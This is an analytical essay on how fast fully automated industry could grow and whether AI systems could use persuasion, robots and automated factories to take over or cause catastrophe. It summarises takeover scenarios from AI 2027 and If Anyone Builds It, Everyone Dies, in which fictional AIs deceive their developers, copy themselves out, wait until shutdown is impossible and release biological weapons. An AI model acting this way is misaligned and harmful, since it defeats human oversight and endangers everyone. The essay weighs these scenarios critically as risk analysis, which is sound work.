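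The table is therefore probably too optimistic about energy. Its third row doubles the equipment needed for mining and for oil and gas, which lowers the rate to 0.70. But when Binder models an economy that runs entirely on electricity, the rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, before any construction delays. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. A clean economy using present technology would probably take closer to two years than one to double, as Binder says in his later article.

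Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because equipment sitting in an unfinished factory could otherwise be making more equipment. Binder assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. If buildings took two years to become useful, that change alone would reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49. He expects robot crews working around the clock to build quickly, but six months leaves little time for permits or the long waits for large transformers.

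The last row uses a standard economic model of how people divide income between spending and investing. In the model, returns this high lead people to reinvest enough for the economy to grow at a little over half its maximum rate. If they reinvested only a fifth of their income, as Americans do now, and growth fell in proportion, the growth rate would be about 0.12 per year and the economy would double in nearly six years. That would still be several times faster than any rich country grows today.

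### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, so the first doubling would take longer.

A simple model shows roughly how much longer. Suppose the existing economy produces Y a year and invests a share i of that in a new, fully automated sector. The new sector starts with no capital and reinvests everything it makes, so its capital k grows at rate g in addition to the money coming in:

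dk/dt = gk + iY.

After T years, the sector has k = (iY/g)(e^(gT) − 1). Total output has doubled when the new sector can produce as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output takes v dollars of capital, that happens when k = vY. Solving for T gives

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/i).

The United States invests about 13% of its output in physical capital, and it has roughly three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. With g = 0.6,

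T = (1/0.6) × ln(1 + 0.6 × 3 ÷ 0.13) ≈ 4.5 years.

If investors put in only 0.1% of output, the first doubling would take about 12.5 years. This is less than three times as long, even though the investment is smaller by a factor of 130, because the sector soon funds most of its own growth.

Binder also models the transition, with 71 industries competing for one another's output and household consumption never falling below today's level. He tracks energy because every industry needs it and it is slow to expand. He reports that electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The first doubling depends on how long construction takes and how much people save.

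| Construction delay | Share of output saved | Years until energy output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| None | As much as the economy can use | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 50% | 4.3 |
| 1 year | 30% | 6.7 |

Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which roughly matches Epoch AI's estimates for a sudden surge in demand. At first, the boom might create factory jobs. Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction work, and idle plants to reopen with human staff.

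This model's timeline starts when AI can already do all the work and manufacturers have robot designs ready to produce. Any years spent debugging the first fully automated factories would add to that timeline.

### How much faster could later doublings be?

Binder's main calculation keeps technology fixed, but manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar collect studies of how many times production has to double before costs halve. It takes about three doublings for the economy as a whole and only 0.2 for computer chips. They think robots would need between one and five. Halving the cost of robots would double their growth rate, because the same output would build twice as many.

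Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The total time for any number of doublings stays below

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years.

Taken literally, this means infinite output after six years, so some physical limit has to stop the acceleration first. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate that limit. They suggest that machines could eventually double their numbers in days or weeks, since fruit flies can do so in days under ideal conditions and rats in about six weeks.

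Binder uses energy to estimate the limit on industrial growth in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A power system cannot double faster than it can produce the energy needed to build another one. Binder calculates that solar power built with current methods takes 1.6 years to produce that much energy. Today's panels last about 25 years, far longer than necessary if the economy doubles every few months. He therefore designed a thin plastic panel that lasts one year, along with the lightest batteries and power lines that would work. Even after he includes the factories and delays, this system could double in 16 days.

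This is a long way from a working power supply. The panels use a type of solar cell that nobody makes on a large scale, and researchers have run a key part of the battery for only hundreds of hours. Binder also says that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might hold growth back more than energy does. The calculation suggests that doublings in weeks may be physically possible, but it provides little evidence about whether a whole economy could grow that fast.

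Nanotechnology would face some of the same limits, because tiny machines would still need to store power overnight and send it over long distances. Binder says energy needs would rule out doubling in several days unless the machines used the energy where they collected it. One commenter on *The industrial explosion* thinks Davidson and Hadshar underrate superintelligence and that growth would be faster than they describe. Another suggests growing masses of small, fast-breeding organisms and merging them into large biological robots, which could then build ordinary factories. Living things show that small machines can copy themselves quickly, but nobody has built any that can also make steel or chips.

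### Weak links

A strong reason to expect slower growth is that a few tasks may resist automation. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. In their model, automation gradually speeds up growth over 75 years, but output is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

A simple formula shows why the gain can be so small. Suppose machines do half the tasks in an economy and people do the other half, and a surplus of one kind of work is a poor substitute for the other. If M is the amount of machine work and H the amount of human work, output might be

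Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/M + 0.5/H).

When machine work and human work both equal 1, output is 1. If machines do ten times as much work while people do the same amount, output rises to only 1.8, and even unlimited machine work cannot raise it above 2.

Binder replies that people would change jobs. If machines took over 19 tasks in 20, everyone could move to the last one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, by which time he expects AI to have automated the last task too. This argument is stronger if most people can learn the last task quickly than if the task is, say, repairing chip-making equipment, which takes years of training. As long as even one task still needed people, this channel would also fail the test of independence.

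The Stanford forecast assumes that automation will continue gradually rather than reach every task, so it does not contradict Binder's calculation. Its numbers are also uncertain, because the economists asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over each year. They warn that the results are likely to change.

A related argument is that new ideas are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises forecasts based on theories in which growth comes from research, though it expects AI to speed up science and technology considerably. The difficulty of finding new ideas may be a problem for forecasts of doublings in weeks, but not for Binder's first few doublings, which use the production methods of 2017.

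### The chip bottleneck

Averages for 398 industries can hide a shortage of one essential product, which is most likely to be advanced chips. Making them requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and it depends on specialised suppliers. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts ASML's output at about 65 machines a year, with a wait of 12 to 18 months for each. But that article assumes that AI can do the engineering while there are no robots to do the physical work, so it describes a more limited form of automation than Binder does.

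Commenters put the same problem to Binder. He replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that starting more production earlier can make up for long waits. He added that he had not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. One commenter answered that money may not be enough to expand such a complex industry so quickly, and that chips might become the limit by the fourth doubling, if not by the first.

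How fast industry could grow depends mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. On Binder's central figures, 100 million robots working around the clock would need about 3.3 million servers, costing around $1.4 trillion with their data centres. That is a huge order, but the computing industry could plausibly fill it over several years. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, the cost would be around $140 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Binder accepts that very inefficient AI could slow growth considerably, though he expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

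If chips turned out to be scarce, automated industry would have a strong incentive to make more. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots build and run chip factories, the chips run more AI systems, and those systems design better robots. The loop would start slowly, because robots would first have to learn some of the most precise work in manufacturing.

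### Who would buy it all, and who would allow it?

One reader asked Binder who would be "buying a car every other day" in an economy that doubled that fast. Demand is not much of a problem for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than 3.3 doublings. But people also need money to buy things, and if robots had taken their jobs, many would depend on shares or state payments for income.

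After that, growth would depend on somebody wanting more factories for their own sake. Other commenters suggested arms races and projects to remake the world. Governments or companies might also keep reinvesting because a rival that did so would soon outgrow them. With a growth rate of 0.8, a country that reinvested everything would produce more than twice as much after two years as an equal-sized rival that reinvested half. Such competition could keep an explosion going without consumers, but it doesn't explain why everyone would choose to take part.

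Binder argues that, because of the same competition, regulation could delay the explosion but not stop it. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to a neighboring state, and if the United States bans them, China will build them. This argument seems right for ordinary factories but much weaker if chips are the bottleneck, because a handful of governments could restrict the supply of chipmaking machines.

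Slow adoption might matter more than outright bans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will spread only as fast as people, companies and institutions can change. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign them. Binder replies that AGI would be more like a supply of skilled workers than a new kind of engine, since it could fit into existing jobs. He adds that a few years of slow adoption matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

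The comparison with skilled workers is persuasive for office jobs, where an AI system can use the same software as everyone else, but less so for physical work, where even BMW's small humanoid trial required changes to the plant. However, slow adoption by existing companies would not necessarily hold back a new company that built automated factories from scratch. In the simple model of the transition, even a small initial investment is enough.

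### How likely is the premise?

The objections above show that growth could be slower than estimated, with industry perhaps doubling every two to six years instead of every year. But none of them shows that growth would stay near 3% if machines could do all the work. Binder's calculation is strong evidence that growth would be well above 3% in that case, because it is based on how industries already produce things and its result holds under large changes in the assumptions.

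Binder's work provides almost no evidence that full automation will happen. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that it won't. He says they may be right, but that this is a question about technology, not economics. Someone who shared a podcast interview with Binder (Moorhouse, 2026) on a forum wrote that he shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood".

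Binder argues separately that AGI would bring capable robots. An AI system that could do every remote job would have to be good at spatial reasoning, prediction and real-time control, the same skills it needs to operate machinery. He also points out that people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the 1940s, including handling radioactive material, building undersea structures and performing surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a simple two-fingered hook. If a person can do a job through a machine, the machine's body is good enough, and automating the job requires only an AI that can control it.

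This is a good argument that crude hands can do a lot. But as Binder says, people used remote control only where nobody could be present, which usually means it was slower or more expensive than doing the job in person. The argument also doesn't show that AI will soon control machines as well as people do. In Figure's tests, its humanoids worked slowly and finished just over half of three simple household chores. Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical work to be harder to automate than office work, partly because recordings of it are expensive to collect, so there could be a long gap between AGI and fully automated industry.

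A company could test the hardware separately from the AI by having remote operators run and maintain a small factory through robots for a year, with nobody allowed on site. If they succeeded, the remaining obstacle would be AI control. If people often had to go in to make repairs, better AI alone would not be enough.

An industrial explosion would also show up in economic data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* compares recent figures for output growth and other measures with the range expected from past behaviour, and treats a reading at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence. But total output would probably be a late sign. In Binder's model, machinery and metal production double within months, years before energy production does, so orders for machine tools and steel should be among the first figures to jump.

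## Could these channels together lead to a catastrophe?

Published accounts of catastrophe usually combine several channels, because each is limited on its own. Persuasion has no physical effect until somebody acts on it. A hacked power grid stays down only until engineers restore it, as they did in Ukraine. Somebody has to make robots before they can work without human help. A fully automated economy would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, but an AI system would first need people to build it. In a RAND scenario, an AI system controls robots, drones, water supplies and power supplies at once.

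### What AI systems still need from people

A system that killed or drove away the people who supply its electricity and chips would soon stop running. Without staff, most grids would probably fail within days, because many power stations need regular fuel and someone has to deal with faults. Chips would last longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from hardware problems, but software handled nearly all the interruptions without much human work. If 9% of chips broke permanently each year, about 62% would still work after five years (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62).

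A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might therefore run for some years with very little repair. But it could not expand or replace its chips, and chipmaking would probably be among the last industries that robots could run alone. An AI system that needed a whole automated economy would have to wait longer before turning against people than one that needed only enough machines to survive while it built the rest. It could also keep some people working for it by paying or threatening them.

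### The robot build-up in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, a fictional American company finds evidence that its most advanced model, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of managers and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims.

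| Date in the story | What happens | Main channel |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials, lobbies the government and wins more freedom to act | Persuading people |
| 2028 | Workers build factories in special economic zones, with Agent-5 directing them through phones and smart glasses | Instructing people |
| End of 2028 | The factories make a million robots a month | Speeding up industry |
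| 2029 | American and Chinese AI systems arrange a sham peace deal and merge into one system; its robots spread beyond the first zones | Persuading people and controlling robots |
| Mid-2030 | The merged system releases biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors | Controlling robots |

Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in late 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits until robots can do the work that keeps it running.

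The persuasion in this story is fairly ordinary. AI Futures Project says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials talk to it for hours every day, and much of its advice fits what they already want. This makes the first step easier to believe than a chatbot persuading a stranger to commit treason, although no trial has tested this kind of persuasion.

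The robot build-up is much harder to believe on this schedule. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 200 times the humanoid shipments expected for 2026. Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030, two years later than in the story. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the story's robots come in many forms, and superintelligent AI systems design them and run the factories. But the schedule then depends on AI getting far more out of factories than people can, and there is little evidence of this so far.

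AI Futures Project has since changed its forecast dates several times. At the start of 2026 it expected superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then brought forward their forecast of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November Kokotajlo said the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all.

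These revisions are to the software dates, and earlier software doesn't bring the robots forward by the same amount, because someone still has to build the factories. The software dates are also disputed. Naam points out that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than in the original scenario.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's story

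The takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies more on secrecy. It involves Sable, an AI built by a fictional company, Galvanic.

1. Sable copies itself out of Galvanic's computers by hacking.
2. It gets money online, rents computers to run on, and pays or deceives people into helping it.
3. Some of this help gives it the use of a biology laboratory, where it has a virus made that later causes cancer in the people it infects.
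4. With many workers ill or dead, companies and governments hand more jobs to AI systems and robots. They also put more computing power into AI in the hope of finding treatments.
5. Sable becomes superintelligent and develops extremely small machines that make people unnecessary. Humanity dies as the machines take over the planet's resources.

Sable still needs people to run factories and power stations, so it does not try to kill everyone with the virus. Instead, it creates a labour shortage that gives people a reason to replace themselves with robots. This could easily fail, since a plague would also take workers away from the factories that make robots and chips. The final step is even weaker, because nobody has built the kind of machines it needs.

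Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast. They argue that you can be sure a much better chess player will beat you without being able to predict the moves. But chess players start with equal pieces, and a strong player who starts without a queen can lose to a weaker one. An AI system that starts without power stations, factories or an army has a much greater disadvantage. The comparison would be more convincing if the system already controlled some of these.

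### A small group with automated forces

People could also use these channels to seize power for themselves, which would be misuse rather than misalignment. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to a coup, the need for many people to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners planned an assault on the Russian parliament building in Moscow, but the elite soldiers they were counting on refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within a day.

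A coup with AI might begin when a head of state or a company's executives gain exclusive control of very capable models, or secretly train widely used models to be loyal to them. They use these models to plan the coup and to persuade or outmanoeuvre officials. The army then deploys drones and robots, and the plotters use their hidden control to command these machines without soldiers' cooperation. Finally, automated offices and factories replace civil servants and workers who might strike.

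This account requires the least automation. The group can keep loyal engineers to maintain the equipment and has to replace only the people who might refuse its orders. But today's machines would not be enough, because soldiers still charge, arm and launch most small drones.

Binder takes the argument beyond the coup. Governments have always needed citizens as soldiers and taxpayers, he writes, and this has given citizens some power over their rulers. A state with automated industry and weapons would no longer need them for either role. Binder compares such a state to countries whose rulers live off oil revenue and can ignore their people.

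Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The danger therefore seems greatest where a few people control the machines before courts, parliaments or voters have any say over them.

Automated industry could also shift power between countries. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. That may be true of conventional weapons, but a country with four times as many drones would still have to fear a rival's nuclear missiles unless it could reliably stop them.

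### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions could gradually stop responding to human wishes, even without an attack, a hostile AI system or a sudden leap in AI ability.

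In this process, AI systems act through all five channels, mostly to do things people have asked for. Managers and ministers begin to follow AI advice because it is usually better than their own judgment. AI systems hire and supervise the remaining workers, then run the equipment and the robots that replace them. Automated companies grow faster than those that keep human staff, and governments come to rely on the automated companies for revenue. People then have much less bargaining power if they want to reverse any of these changes.

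*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford food and shelter. Binder estimates that within about a decade of full automation, everyone in the world could have the living standard of a wealthy American. A government could tax the machines and share the proceeds, so mass poverty would be the result of political failure, not physical scarcity. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people could by then have lost the political influence they needed to prevent it.

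This account solves the maintenance problem most easily, because people automate the power stations and repair shops themselves to save money. Its weakness is that it gives people a lot of time to object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a chip shortage or an angry electorate could interrupt that progress. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so if each step makes most voters richer and the loss of influence becomes obvious only near the end.

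### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Vermeer's team at RAND set out in 2025 to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical of the threat at the start. Vermeer's account in Scientific American makes the work sound more like a feasibility study than the war-gaming The Sociable describes. The researchers worked through how a hostile AI system might use each of three known dangers.

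| Danger | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even if the system launched all 12,000 or so warheads | People are too spread out, and the smoke would fall short of what followed the dinosaurs' asteroid |
| Engineered disease | Plausibly, with several pathogens spread quickly around the world | Isolated communities |
| Climate change | Yes, with a few hundred megatons of extremely strong greenhouse gases | Making them without international monitors noticing |

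Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death, as the disease case shows. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, the pathogen would have to kill 99.99995%. The AI system would then have to find the remaining communities while the economy that kept it running was collapsing.

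Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI system that met all four of the study's requirements (the aim of causing extinction, control of physical systems, the ability to persuade people and avoid detection, and the ability to survive without people), perhaps unintentionally. But he says none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. He opposes shutting down AI development, and recommends reducing nuclear weapons, limiting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics, and researching AI safety.

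The study examined only three dangers, and its standard was total extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that a system already in control of the world would be in no hurry. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people make weapons under a false pretext. This is a good answer to the problem of isolated survivors, but it doesn't explain how the system gained control in the first place, which is the harder question.

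### The case for doubt

A takeover needs many things to go right, one after another. If a plan has five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 3% chance of success (0.5⁵). In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus calls the *AI 2027* scenario conceivable but says a different future is vastly more likely.

An AI system would also face opponents with their own AI. Companies can use AI models to monitor other models, repair software flaws before intruders find them, and look for suspicious orders of DNA or equipment. Defenders also start out owning nearly everything that matters, including the data centres, the power stations and the army. They can make mistakes and try again, which a hostile system may not be able to do if it is caught early.

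Finally, the physical steps are slow and hard to hide. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, making 12 million humanoids a year would take about 24 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The factories would be visible from satellites, suppliers would know about them, and governments would have to allow them. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the sceptics' view that construction times and regulation would stretch the whole process over decades. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, also expects "enormous inertia" in the real world to delay any complete change in society. He adds that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to happen.

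### How good are the replies?

Yudkowsky calls the multiplication of many small probabilities the "multiple-stage fallacy". One problem is that the steps are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that future AI systems will be so capable that they succeed at each of five steps 95% of the time. Otherwise, they succeed at each step only 5% of the time. The average chance per step is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five is

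0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.39.

That is about 13 times the sceptics' figure. The 95% and 5% are invented, but the example shows that the disagreement is over how capable AI systems will become, not over how many steps a scenario has. Marcus's point has a similar limit, because although any one detailed scenario is very unlikely, many different ones could lead to the same outcome.

Partial success could also be catastrophic. Nuclear war does not meet RAND's test for extinction, but Vermeer still calls it "cataclysmic". A system that took control of one large country would cause a catastrophe even if it never completed the later steps.

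I think the strongest reply is that people may hand over control willingly, which a purely technical analysis would miss. In *AI 2027*, the company detects the problem in time but carries on because of competition with China. An AI system with permission to run factories does not have to defeat the defenders, because they are its customers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that by November 2026 people were openly debating "Handoverism", the idea that building superintelligence means handing power to it. RAND sees a similar vulnerability in robots. It warns about combining AGI with machines that are mobile, dexterous and able to run AI models on board, but finds few ways to restrict this without making a country less competitive.

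The argument from visibility is also weaker if people hand over control willingly. Everyone would see the new factories, but many would take them as a sign of success. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* says that governments have no common framework for analysing such incidents and that experts disagree about the best warning signs. Officials might therefore watch the whole build-up without agreeing on when to stop it.

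Fast industrial growth would leave less time to respond, but how much less depends on the doubling time. An automated sector that starts at 1% of the size of today's economy needs about 6.6 doublings to match it. That would take around 150 years at today's growth rates, under seven years if the sector doubled every year, and under seven months if it doubled every month. Seven years is enough for a determined government to act, so the argument that growth would leave too little time is convincing only if growth becomes much faster than present production methods allow, or if governments spend most of that time debating what to do.

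### What forecasters estimate

Most forecasts cover only the final outcome, not the physical steps that would lead to it. Vermeer says forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0% and 10%, and his team doubted that such figures were useful for policy. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median estimate was 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records and 3% among AI experts. We can't tell from either figure whether the forecasters doubted that AI systems would be hostile or that hostile systems could do much harm.

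The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came closer to separating the two in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He broke the danger into six steps and estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. For one step, he estimated a 40% chance that AI systems already seeking power and doing great damage would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity. The 40% is one person's judgment from before the recent progress in AI, and it covers all the channels together.

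Warnings became much more urgent in November 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a "reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects the systems that emerge from an intelligence explosion to be able to develop new weapons very quickly and to overpower humanity easily. Mother Jones reports that most people in their field still think such extreme risks are more likely years than months away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control during 2027.

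Much of this alarm followed a METR report on work inside Anthropic. It found that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the finding. Even if it is right, it concerns software and is not direct evidence about who would build the robots or keep the electricity running.

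Denain and Rivière come closest to forecasting a physical step in their work on robot production, where they assume that robots become capable and that people run the expansion. Forecasters could ask more direct questions, such as when a power station and the data centre it supplies will run for a full year without anyone entering either site, or when robots will replace a failed transformer with one that other robots built, without human help. The answers would show whether people who expect a takeover within a few years also expect machines to be able to maintain themselves by then, or think an AI system could take control while people still did the repairs.
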